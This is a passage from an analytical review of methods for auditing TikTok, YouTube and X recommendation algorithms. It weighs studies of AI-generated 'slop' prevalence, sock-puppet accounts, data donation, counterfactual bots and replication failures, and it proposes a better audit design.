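It is less clear what the tester was counting. Kapwing defines slop in one place as "careless, low-quality content" made to farm views or sway opinion, and in its methodology as anything with obvious AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voiceovers. A careful science animation with obviously artificial images meets the second definition but not the first. The two tests may also have used different rules, because the 104 YouTube videos are "AI-generated" in the earlier report and "AI brainrot" in the later one. The heading above the 59% result also raises doubts about how well the report was checked, because it reads "One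 in Three TikToks a New User Sees Is AI Slop". The count and the percentage agree, so the heading is probably the mistake, perhaps left over from the 33% brainrot figure for YouTube.

Kapwing doesn't state the TikTok account's country, its declared age or how long the tester watched each video. Viewing time could matter a lot, because a tester may watch doubtful clips for longer while deciding whether they are AI-made, and 500 videos are more than enough for TikTok to adjust its recommendations in response.

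Something similar may have happened in the YouTube test, where the first 16 Shorts included no slop or brainrot. If every video had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, none of the first 16 would be AI-generated only about 2% of the time. YouTube may show new users safer videos at first, or the feed may have been reacting to the tester. In either case, 21% is an average over a feed that was changing.

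The claim that TikTok shows nearly three times as much slop as YouTube is less well supported than either platform's count. It rests on one account per platform, tested seven months apart, and AI video may have become more common on both in between. By the effective-sample formula given earlier, 500 videos from one account are equivalent to about 19 independent ones if the within-account correlation is 0.05, and about five if it is 0.2. The gap between 59% and 21% is larger than chance would explain at a correlation of 0.05, but not at 0.2.

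*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) notes that the 59% figure comes from a single account and that Kapwing, which sells video tools, has a commercial interest in the subject. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the count, which would take a few people a day or two.

### What the tag pages add

Kapwing also claims that nearly 60% of TikToks served to children are AI slop, but it based this on 2,000 videos featured on the pages of child-related hashtags, not on what a child's account was shown. It classed 1,147 of the videos (57.4%) as slop. On the #cartoonkids page, 97 of 100 videos were slop, compared with about one in ten for #babytok, so a different list of tags could have produced a far higher or lower overall figure.

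The tag pages are more useful for showing where AI video is concentrated. Kapwing checked 10,742 videos in 20 categories. Kids had the highest share of AI video, followed by Science and Education (35.0%), Health (33.8%) and History (33.5%). Fitness, Music and Fashion were all below 2%. If TikTok shows new users a lot of cartoons and "amazing facts" videos, their feeds will contain a lot of AI content even if the ranking does not depend on how a video was made.

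Press coverage blurred these distinctions. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the 59% to the study of 10,742 videos, although the figure came from a test of one account. SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* inferred that YouTube was "habitually and intentionally exposing new users" to slop. But Kapwing had said that only Google could know whether the figure reflected the algorithm or the volume of uploads.

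The same uncertainty applies to TikTok, although there is a little evidence about its uploads. The company said in November 2025 that it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. According to Particle.news' *TikTok Tests Control to Let Users Dial AI-Generated Videos Up or Down*, it also said that AI content was a small share of more than 100 million daily uploads. At that rate, 1.3 billion videos equal about 13 days of total uploads. If the share is small and Kapwing's account was typical, AI videos make up a far larger share of what TikTok shows new users than of what people upload. However, Particle.news is an aggregator and gives no percentage, and TikTok can count only the AI videos it recognises. Many uploads also reach hardly anyone, so most popular genres would look amplified in this comparison.

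The May figure may also be out of date. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* that TikTok would test ways to detect accounts posting AI spam about politics, finance and medicine. Cartoon cats fall outside those topics, though, so a new user's feed may not have changed much.

### AI content in search results

Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited search results instead of feeds because they reasoned that a feed depends too much on whether the user engages with AI content. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues opened new accounts with Spanish, German and Polish IP addresses in June 2025, searched for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump, and labelled the top 30 results for each. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, with little difference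 between the countries. The figure for Instagram was between 2% and 5% (the paper's table and text give different figures).

Their labelling was more careful than Kapwing's. Two people judged each post independently, without seeing its caption, hashtags or AI tag, and after a practice round they disagreed on only about 4% of posts. But the choice of hashtags probably raised the share, because the team picked topics partly for their viral AI images, such as the Pope in designer clothes. Kapwing's tag pages suggest that a search for #fashion would have found almost no AI content.

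Search results also come from a ranking algorithm, and the study had no baseline to compare them with. Stanusch and colleagues saved the first 100 results for each hashtag but labelled only the top 30. Labelling the other 70 would have let them check whether AI posts were more common near the top, a rough test of whether TikTok's search ranking favours them.

### Accounts that mass-produce AI videos

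More than 80% of the AI posts in the TikTok search results came from accounts that specialise in mass-producing such content. In a follow-up, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) monitored 354 of these accounts from mid-August to mid-September 2025. Together they had posted 43,798 items and received more than 4.5 billion views, or roughly 100,000 per post.

The team found most of these accounts with a puppet. They set up a TikTok account in Italy, opened a few dozen known AI posts on it, and then scrolled the For You feed in three two-hour sessions, watching AI posts to the end and skipping the rest. This led them to producers that TikTok was already recommending to someone who liked AI videos, so they were less likely to find unsuccessful producers. The 4.5 billion views show that AI content can reach a huge audience, but they don't measure its share of TikTok viewing.

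Within this group, posting more did little to increase views. None of the ten accounts that posted most during the month was among the ten most viewed. The correlation between posts and views was 0.20, so posting volume accounts for about 4% of the variation in views. One account uploaded 167 videos that averaged 915 views each, while the most viewed account drew 98 million views in the month. TikTok evidently doesn't promote everything these producers make, and they seem to depend on occasional hits. The study lacks the same figures for human creators who post on similar subjects, so it can't show whether an AI video is more likely than a human one to become a hit.

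### Samples weighted by views

The SIMODS project avoided the problem of choosing a typical account by sampling posts in proportion to their views. Its results appear in *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, which the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback published in March 2026. The project collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, then drew 500 posts per platform and country. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. A category's share of the sample therefore estimates its share of all viewing, which no set of puppets can measure.

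Professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading, and the project calculated:

prevalence = misleading / (misleading + credible + unverifiable) × 100%

For each misleading post, they also recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video. The last column below multiplies the other two.

| Platform | Misleading posts | AI-generated share of misleading posts | AI-generated misleading posts, as a share of the total |
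|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The 24% is the AI share of misleading TikTok posts on five subjects, including health, migration and the war in Ukraine. One misleading AI video on YouTube featured an invented "Dr. Isabela Navarro," who claimed that honey raises testosterone. The fact-checkers didn't look for AI in the accurate posts, so the project's data can't show how much AI content people see overall, or whether AI videos are more likely than others to mislead.

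The figures for misleading posts may also overstate how often people see such posts in ordinary browsing. Most platforms refused to supply random samples, so the project searched for about 100 keywords per language, and half of these were ambiguous terms or terms linked to misinformation, such as "climate scam". The comparison between platforms is rough too, because X and Facebook carry many text posts, and the fact-checkers did not look for AI in these.

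Science Feedback reports a measure similar to amplification, which it calls the "misinformation premium". It divides the interactions that unreliable accounts receive per post and per follower by the same figure for credible accounts. The premium was about 11 on YouTube, 10 on X and only 2 on TikTok, which had the highest prevalence of misleading posts, so a platform can rank high on prevalence and low on a measure of relative reach. The premium isn't amplification in the sense used here, because followers of unreliable accounts may comment and share more regardless of how the platform ranks posts. The same calculation for AI and human accounts would still be useful.

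Platforms' own reports of their moderation decisions don't settle the question either. Under the DSA, platforms submit these decisions to a public EU database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts about 19 million demotions of "synthetic media" there up to April 2026. This count doesn't show that platforms demote content for being AI-generated, because the category describes the item and not the reason for the decision. A platform may have demoted an AI video for being spam.

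### The audits that are missing

Academics have the tools to test properly for AI-generated content but have used them to study other subjects, such as politics and, in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, advertising to minors. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) has puppets visit news articles on other sites and compares YouTube's homepage before and after. None of these audits measures how much of a feed is AI-generated.

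Outsiders also don't seem to have tested TikTok's main control for AI content. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) announced a trial of a setting that lets users see more or less of it. PC Gamer quoted TikTok as saying that the setting was meant to "tailor" the feed, not to remove AI videos entirely. In the closest published test, Kaplan and colleagues studied the "Not interested" button but did not cover AI content.

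Testing the AI setting would require labels that don't come from TikTok, because the setting can presumably act only on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-made. Stanusch and colleagues found that 55% of the AI posts they collected had no AI label or disclosure. Suppose 40 of every 100 videos in a feed are AI-generated and TikTok recognises 20 of them. If the setting replaces those 20 with human videos, an auditor who counts TikTok's tags will find no AI content, even though the other 20 AI videos remain.

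### A design that would settle the question

A test of whether TikTok amplifies AI video could start with passive accounts created in the same week with the same country and declared age. Software would skip every video after a random 0.2 to 2 seconds, as Kaplan and colleagues' baseline accounts did, so that a curious tester couldn't accidentally train the feed by lingering on a video. It would identify each video by reading the app's network traffic. Kaplan and colleagues did this because pressing "Share" to get a link might register as interest. People would label the videos later.

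Other accounts would watch AI videos to the end, and a matching set would watch human-made videos on the same subjects. Without the matching set, an auditor couldn't tell an interest in AI cat cartoons from an interest in cat cartoons generally. Copies of the AI-watching accounts would switch on TikTok's "see less" setting for a separate comparison.

| Comparison | What a higher AI share in the first would mean | Main difficulty |
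|---|---|---|
| Passive accounts and a random sample of uploads | TikTok shows newcomers more AI video than people post | TikTok's research interface doesn't provide random samples |
| Passive accounts and a view-weighted sample | Newcomers see more AI video than users in general | Collecting a broad enough pool of posts |
| Profiled and non-profiled feeds in the EU | TikTok's profile of the user adds AI video | Both feeds may favour popular AI videos |
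| AI-watching and human-watching accounts | The feed responds to AI video itself, not just to its subject | Finding human videos that match |
| AI-watching accounts with the setting off and on | The setting works | Labelling without TikTok's tags |

The auditors would write their labelling rule before collecting any data. Two people would then label each video without knowing which account saw it or whether TikTok had tagged it. The auditors would mix in clips of known origin to measure the labellers' error rates. TikTok's newest checking tool could confirm some labels, since anyone can upload a video to see whether TikTok's own AI features made it (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls*).

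The number of accounts depends on the size of the difference that the auditors want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent videos:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For AI shares of 30% and 20%, n is 290. With 200 labelled videos per account, each group needs 16 accounts if the within-account correlation is 0.05, and 60 if it is 0.2. With only 50 labelled videos per account, the second figure rises only to 63, and the number of videos to label falls from 12,000 per group to 3,150. A team would need spare accounts because TikTok removes some, but Morosini and colleagues kept 826 running on X, so the scale is realistic. Running the same design on YouTube in the same weeks would also show whether the gap Kapwing found between the platforms is real.

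If AI videos made up a larger share of what the passive accounts saw than of what people upload, there would be two possible explanations. TikTok might favour videos because they are AI-made, or it might favour videos that hold attention, which mass producers work hard to make. Researchers could test this by posting AI-made and human-made versions of the same short clip from new accounts and comparing how many people TikTok shows each version to.

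## Do fake accounts see what real users see?

When Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TikTok's recommendations had a Republican skew, TikTok dismissed the audit as an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" that did not reflect how people use the app. The objection concerns ecological validity, or how well results from a test setting hold for real users in everyday conditions.

A year earlier, TikTok had made more specific objections to tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had opened new accounts before elections in Romania, Germany and Poland. The group reported that in Poland, TikTok showed the accounts five times as much content supporting the nationalist presidential candidate as the centrist one. According to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025), TikTok replied that the group had used only three to nine accounts per study, for 10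 to 20 minutes a session, and had not repeated its tests. Those criticisms don't apply to the *Nature* study, which used hundreds of week-long runs and untrained control accounts. That study still faces the claim that even a large, careful set of fake accounts is shown different content from what real users see.

The puppets in the TikTok audit differed from real users in several ways. They were at most a week old, while many users have years of history. Each showed an interest in one side of politics and nothing else. TikTok learned about them from what they watched, not from friends or creators they followed. The audit also ran equal numbers of Democratic and Republican accounts, regardless of how many real users behave like each.

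### New accounts with a single interest

After their training, the accounts in the *Nature* study did not behave much like people, because they watched the first ten seconds of every recommended video, whatever it showed (Dolan, 2026, *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*). A real Democrat might swipe past a video attacking the party, or watch it to the end in anger, and TikTok could respond to either. The audit measured what TikTok offers before it sees such reactions. Watching for ten seconds is also not quite a neutral signal, because it covers most of a 12-second clip but very little of a three-minute one. If one party's videos tended to be shorter, the accounts would have seemed more interested in them.

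Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, told Dolan that long-time TikTok users may have different experiences. Data from real users give some idea of how different. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used data donation, in which people obtain their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. EU data-protection law entitles users to that history. For this study, 347 people donated histories covering 9.2 million video views.

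The researchers took the first 1,000 videos shown to each of 220 donors. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50. For comparison, they ran five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random, and they shuffled the real videos between users.

| Feed | Videos that met at least one condition |
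|---|---|
| Real users | just over 50% |
| Five random bots | 31% |
| Real videos shuffled between users | 20% |

The 20% match rate in the shuffled feeds estimates how often matches occur by chance. Subtracting it from the real users' 50% gives 30%, so Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok draws on known interests for 30–50% of what it shows people.

The random bots got less personalised feeds than the average person, but their 31% matches the average for the least personalised quarter of donors. Puppets with one strong interest probably get feeds that are more personalised than those of real users. Baumann and colleagues' accounts liked every video that matched their interest, which was more than half of everything they saw. The least personalised quarter of donors liked 3% of their videos and the most personalised quarter liked 14%, so the accounts gave TikTok much clearer signals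 than people do.

The donated data are more reassuring about new accounts. The personalised share levelled off after about 100 videos, so a puppet that has watched several hundred may already be past the fastest change. However, the data cover only the first 1,000 videos in each of 220 histories, which is still early in a user's life and amounts to about 2% of the donated views. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, accounts that expressed an interest by liking videos got a varied feed at first and a much more concentrated one after about 1,000 videos. This is weak evidence too, because those accounts used TikTok's website, and TikTok may ignore some likes made there.

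Fake accounts may distort results more by having only one interest than by being new. When Pecher and colleagues trained accounts on cooking as well as a contentious topic, cooking dominated the feed from the start. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, which used puppets posing as minors, lists giving each puppet a single interest among its limitations because real adolescents usually have several that overlap.

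### Bots that copy real viewers

A puppet can have a realistic history if it copies a real one. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, did this to find out whether YouTube's recommendations or people's own choices lead them to partisan videos. The "counterfactual" is what the same person would have watched by following recommendations alone. The experiment worked as follows:

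1. The researchers took a run of 120 videos from the history of a real person. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, records.
2. Four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos in the same order. Each video played for half as long as the person had watched it, up to a limit of ten minutes. YouTube now had the same evidence about all four.
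3. One bot, the control, went on to the person's next 60 videos.
4. The other three took their next 60 videos from YouTube. One always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, one chose a sidebar suggestion at random, and one chose at random from the homepage.

Every channel had a partisanship score, negative for the left and positive for the right, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The researchers then calculated:

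preference = average score of the control bot's videos − average score of a recommendation-following bot's videos

For someone who watches far-right videos, a positive result means that the person chose more partisan material than YouTube would have supplied.

The team ran this up to three times for each of 125 histories, 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content and 32 from centrists. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control's. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It grew by 0.002–0.003 for each extra far-right video among the first 60, so 30 extra videos would add 0.06–0.09, or about one standard deviation. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. The gap did not change as the bots followed more recommendations, and a smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar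 results.

Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's interests change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history, then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 more videos, their sidebar suggestions were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right user's videos before switching, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

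Haroon and colleagues' puppets, by contrast, received slightly more extreme videos as they followed YouTube's suggestions. Those puppets had watched 100 videos from a single political group, which few people do. In the Nielsen data, 12,969 histories included news, but only 144 of them, from 90 people, were heavy in far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that such an audit can't measure the recommender's effect without a matching account that follows a real person's own choices.

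The word "preference" slightly overstates what the experiment measured. YouTube was already making recommendations when the person watched the later videos, so the control bot's path includes some of the recommender's past influence. The experiment compares people who choose their videos with people who accept whatever comes next, not YouTube with and without recommendations.

The average can also hide how people choose from a list of recommendations. Suppose three of 30 sidebar suggestions are extreme. A bot choosing at random picks an extreme one 10% of the time, while a committed partisan might pick one nearly every time. The recommendations would look moderate on average even though they supplied every extreme video the partisan watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' result is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence that its suggestions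 make no difference to people looking for extreme videos.

The study also has practical limits. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the viewing histories exclude phones. Each video gets its channel's score, so a moderate video on a partisan channel counts as partisan. The experiments took place in early 2023, after changes in 2019 that YouTube says cut viewing of "borderline content" by 50–70%, so the findings can't settle whether earlier complaints were right.

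### What is in real people's feeds?

Researchers can also study real users' feeds directly. For *What's Political on TikTok?*, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues paid 366 American adults in 2023 to install a browser extension, scroll through their own For You feeds and mark each video they considered political. On average, participants marked 17% of their feed as political.

That figure allows a rough check on Pecher and colleagues' audit, in which politics filled 60–80% of the feed for accounts trained on it. The standard deviation among the real users was 17 percentage points, so a feed that was 60% political would be about two and a half standard deviations above their average. The participants also used a broad definition of politics, which included police footage and gender rights. Puppets like these seem to represent an unusually political minority, which is reasonable to study but should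 not be treated as typical of users.

Most of the spread between participants reflects real differences in what they see or in what they call political. Each participant marked only about 41 videos, but with samples of that size, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about six points. The average across all 366 people has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, but a single account, such as the one behind Kapwing's figure for AI slop on TikTok, could fall almost anywhere in a spread this wide.

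Greenfield and colleagues also found almost no videos from politicians. Of the 2,368 videos that participants had marked as political, only one matched a list of accounts run by politicians, candidates and campaigns. In the *Nature* study, many of the channels used to train Democratic accounts belonged to officeholders. A person who watched mainly such channels would be unusual, although 2023 was not an election year and politicians' videos may have been more common in 2024.

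Real users' feeds still overlap a good deal. About 37% of the videos participants saw also appeared in another participant's feed. A new puppet's feed may represent this shared part fairly well, even if it misses the videos TikTok tailors to each person.

Crowdsourced audits have real people's accounts carry out set tasks. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, recruited 99 YouTube users to run a browser extension for nine days. The extension searched for 88 phrases about the 2020 US election. It also played 45 videos that supported, opposed or were neutral about claims of election fraud, and followed the next five suggestions after each. It did the same in a private browser window, which gave every participant an unpersonalised comparison.

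Personalisation barely affected the search results but strongly affected the suggestions. Starting from a video that supported fraud claims led to more misinformation than starting from one that opposed them, but the amount was small. Juneja and colleagues tested the same kind of platform behaviour as a puppet audit, but used accounts with real histories. The researchers still chose the videos, so the results show what YouTube would suggest to these people if they watched such videos, not how often they watch them.

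### Friends, follows and subscriptions

Most puppets have few social ties, and how much that matters seems to vary by platform. On YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated their main experiment with bots that subscribed to the three channels each far-right viewer visited most, and the results hardly changed. But Juneja and colleagues cite a crowdsourced audit which found that people with high racial resentment got more extremist recommendations, typically because they subscribed to extremist channels.

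In the donated TikTok data, 30% of the videos seen by the most personalised quarter of users came from creators they followed, compared with 2% for the least personalised quarter. Vombatkere and colleagues take this as support for Boeker and Urman's bot audit, which also found that following had the largest effect. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because Vombatkere and colleagues' conditions for calling a video personalised included following its creator, so people who follow many creators would score higher by definition.

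On X, auditors have to choose which accounts each puppet follows, and Morosini and colleagues relied on X's own suggestions. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a 2021 audit of Twitter that instead used "archetype puppets", built to resemble users from particular communities. It found that the algorithm showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources popular with both sides. Building archetype puppets takes more work but makes the baseline feed more like a real person's.

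### Experiments with real users on X

X offers the best chance to compare puppets with people, because researchers have measured its algorithmic and chronological feeds with both. Several hundred of the users in Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts of each feed. Morosini and colleagues' puppets browsed both feeds in November 2024.

| Type of post | Share of real users' chronological feeds | Change in their algorithmic feeds | Share of puppets' chronological feeds | Change in their algorithmic feeds |
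|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | +8% | 38.0% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | 14.6% | +20% | 14.9% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 32.0% | +3% | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) |

In both studies, X's algorithm raised the share of right-leaning posts by about a fifth and had little effect on left-leaning ones, even though the two teams worked more than a year apart and used different classifiers.

Real users had about five times as much left-leaning content in their feeds as the puppets, even though most of the personas leaned left. The accounts the puppets followed probably explain some of this gap, and differences in the classifiers and the period may explain the rest. An auditor who reported only prevalence from these puppets would have badly underestimated how much left-leaning content Americans saw on X in 2023. The ratio between the two feeds held up better, because anything unusual about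 a puppet affects both of its feeds.

The ratios agree less well for separate political groups. Among real Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%. Morosini and colleagues' left- and right-leaning puppets both saw increases of a little over 20%, measured as a share of all posts. The real Democrats mostly followed people they agreed with, so even a few conservative posts made a large relative difference.

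Only studies of real people can show whether any of this changes opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties did not change. Moving people off the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, probably in part because they kept following accounts they had started following while using it.

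Gauthier and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. That experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it may have missed effects that had already happened. Gauthier and colleagues also describe a recent experiment on X in which independent researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party.

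Experiments with real users also have problems with ecological validity. Gauthier and colleagues' polling company contacted 13,265 people, of whom 4,965 finished, and paid them to stay on a feed that many had not chosen. Fewer than 800 in either survey ran the extension, which worked only on desktop computers. Greenfield and colleagues' participants also scrolled in a browser, though many people use TikTok on a phone, and they knew that researchers would see the results.

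### Separating the account from the behaviour

Puppets have an advantage that no sample of real users can match. An auditor can change an account's declared age without changing how it behaves. In the notation that Morosini and colleagues use, with s for the declared age and π for the user's behaviour, the difference between two groups of real people splits into two parts:

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] = (E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

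Here Y is the share of dieting videos in the feed. The first bracket is the platform's response to declared age, and the second is its response to behaviour. Suppose dieting videos make up 12% of feeds for real 15-year-olds and 5% for real 40-year-olds. The seven-point difference doesn't show whether the platform treats teenagers differently. To find out, a researcher needs a puppet account that behaves like the 15-year-olds but has a declared age of 40. If dieting videos made up 10% of that account's feed, two of the seven points would come from declared age and five from behaviour.

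Few real people fit that description, and those who do, such as teenagers who lie about their age, are unlikely to volunteer for a study. An auditor can make as many such accounts as the platform will tolerate. Efstratiou and colleagues note that automated accounts can also show what the algorithm does by default, without users' own activity obscuring it. The artificial behaviour that TikTok complains about is what makes this comparison clean.

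The advantage of fake accounts depends on whether the platform would treat real people the same way if they behaved identically. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used fake accounts, but their claim is easier to accept because the accounts' behaviour came from real people.

### Rare and vulnerable users

TikTok's remaining objection, that few people behave like the puppets, is correct when an audit makes a claim about users in general. An auditor can deal with it by weighting. If w is the share of real users who behave like each type of puppet, and x is what that type sees, then:

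average exposure = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Suppose politics fills 70% of the feed for puppets that simulate a strong interest in it and 5% for other puppets. If the audit runs equal numbers of each, the average is 37.5%. If only one real user in ten is that interested, the weighted average is 11.5%. The weights w have to come from data on real users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues took theirs from the Nielsen panel, oversampling far-right viewers and then weighting the results back to their true share.

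Weighting doesn't help researchers learn what happens to a small group of users, because the group barely affects the average. Random samples of real people are also a poor way to study such a group. If one user in 100 belongs to it, a study needs about 5,000 participants to get 50 members, and if one in 1,000 does, it needs about 50,000. Members may also be less willing than others to share what they watch.

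Researchers can't deliberately expose vulnerable people to harmful material. Greenfield and colleagues excluded everyone under 18, although most American teenagers use TikTok, and they note that teenagers may be especially susceptible to political messages. A puppet registered as a 13-year-old can linger on dieting videos for a week without harming anyone. If TikTok responds by sending more of them, the result applies to a small group of children, but the company's safeguards are supposed to protect that group.

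TikTok could still object that these puppets exaggerate how such a child behaves. Replaying real users' viewing histories would answer that objection better than writing more elaborate scripts. Ibrahim and colleagues have said they want to combine bot audits with data from real users, and much of what they would need already exists. A TikTok history obtained under EU law lists the videos a person watched, and the *Nature* study's software could make an account watch a chosen sequence of videos. An auditor could take a history donated by an adult who had recovered from an eating disorder, replay it on several new accounts, and then vary only the declared age or the response to the next video.

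The copies would be imperfect because some videos are no longer available. Vombatkere and colleagues could not retrieve details for about 800,000 of the 4.9 million videos in the donated histories they used, because the videos had been deleted or their creators had made their accounts private. Platforms remove some harmful videos, so the replayed history would probably be milder than the original. If the copies still received a stream of dieting videos, the auditor could reasonably say that TikTok would show a person a similar stream.

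## Why do audits of the same platform disagree?

Two teams trained partisan accounts on TikTok and disagreed about which way its recommendations leaned, and audits of YouTube conflict similarly. The platform may have changed between audits, or the auditors may have measured it differently. More lifelike accounts would not stop these disagreements. Two studies have tested how much the method matters, one by repeating old audits and the other by varying one design choice at a time.

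### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two audits of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, one by Boeker and Urman and the other by Vombatkere and colleagues. The work took about nine person-months over five months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked a description of its database, which the team had to reconstruct, and the link to the other audit's code was broken. The papers also left out details such as how long the accounts watched each video in some tests.

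The team ran 17 scenarios in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's audit. One scenario measured noise, four changed the account's country, seven varied watching, three varied liking and two varied following. Each scenario paired a test account with a control account, and each account was meant to see 250 videos in each of four sessions held about a day apart.

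TikTok had changed a good deal in the meantime. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, far more than in the earlier audits. One of the original scripts had looked for videos about a sports event held that year, so the team had to choose new interests. They also corrected an apparent mistake in the earlier work, in which accounts had watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of other videos.

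The earlier audits had found that following was the strongest signal and that watching more than 75% of a video added little. In the new audit, watching was the strongest signal. Playing a video twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times had a large effect.

However, the ranking of signals depended on how the team measured personalisation. One measure was the fall in the average popularity of recommended videos, since a personalised feed should contain more niche material. Popularity fell by 67% for accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, against 18% for their controls. It fell by only 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer, against 38% for their controls. By this measure, liking and following personalised the feed, but watching for longer did not.

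The other measure was how often videos in the test account's feed shared a hashtag with videos in the control account's feed. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, this overlap fell by about two percentage points over the run, as expected if the feeds were diverging. For accounts that liked random videos, it rose by nine points. By this measure, watching appears to personalise the feed and liking doesn't.

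The team then requested the accounts' data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to check whether TikTok had registered their activity. The watch histories matched the team's logs almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected.

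This makes the comparison between watching and liking hard to trust, though it doesn't prove that the recommender ignored the missing actions. If TikTok never counted the random likes, that test account and its control were effectively identical, and the nine-point change between them was noise, much larger than the two-point change that the team attributed to watching. TikTok may also have recorded likes on its website in 2021 and stopped later, in which case the audits disagree partly because the website changed.

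### Changing one thing at a time on YouTube

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, took the more controlled approach. Each puppet watched 32 training videos and a starting video, then followed YouTube's suggestions for ten steps, recording the 40 or so suggestions at each step. That allows about 40¹⁰ possible routes, or ten quadrillion, so the researchers sent identical puppets down five of them.

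For each design choice, they ran two versions side by side, with both reaching each step within a few seconds of each other. They then subtracted the average difference between identical runs, as Hannák and colleagues had done with Google.

The table gives the remaining effect on the average view count of the recommended videos. An interval that includes zero means the researchers found no significant difference.

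| What the researchers varied | Effect, in millions of views (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Starting video, popular or fringe, after popular training videos | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) |
| Starting video, popular or fringe, after fringe training videos | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) |
| Training videos, popular or fringe, with a popular starting video | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) |
| Training videos, popular or fringe, with a fringe starting video | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) |
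| Logged-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) |
| Clearing the watch history or keeping it | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each training video | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) |
| Clicking a suggestion or loading its address | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) |
| Taking the top or the bottom suggestion | 0.16 (−0.65 to 0.98) |
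| First or tenth step | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) |

One starting video therefore mattered more than the 32 training videos before it. The starting video also changed the topics of the recommendations whichever training set came first, while the training set changed them only when the starting video was fringe. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias. It fits YouTube's statement that the current video largely determines what it suggests next. The bias may not hold for the homepage, which relies more on watch history.

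The result rests on one popular and one fringe starting video, which also covered different subjects, so the exact effect sizes could change with another pair. Still, the choice of starting video could change an auditor's conclusion about whether YouTube draws people towards extremes. An auditor who starts committed partisans on a mainstream music video could find that YouTube moderates their viewing, while one who starts them on a conspiracy video could find the opposite.

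Depth also had a large effect. Suggestions at the first step averaged 13.7 million views and came from a wider range of channels than those at the tenth, which averaged 6.0 million. An audit that stops after two steps will therefore make YouTube look more mainstream than one that continues for ten.

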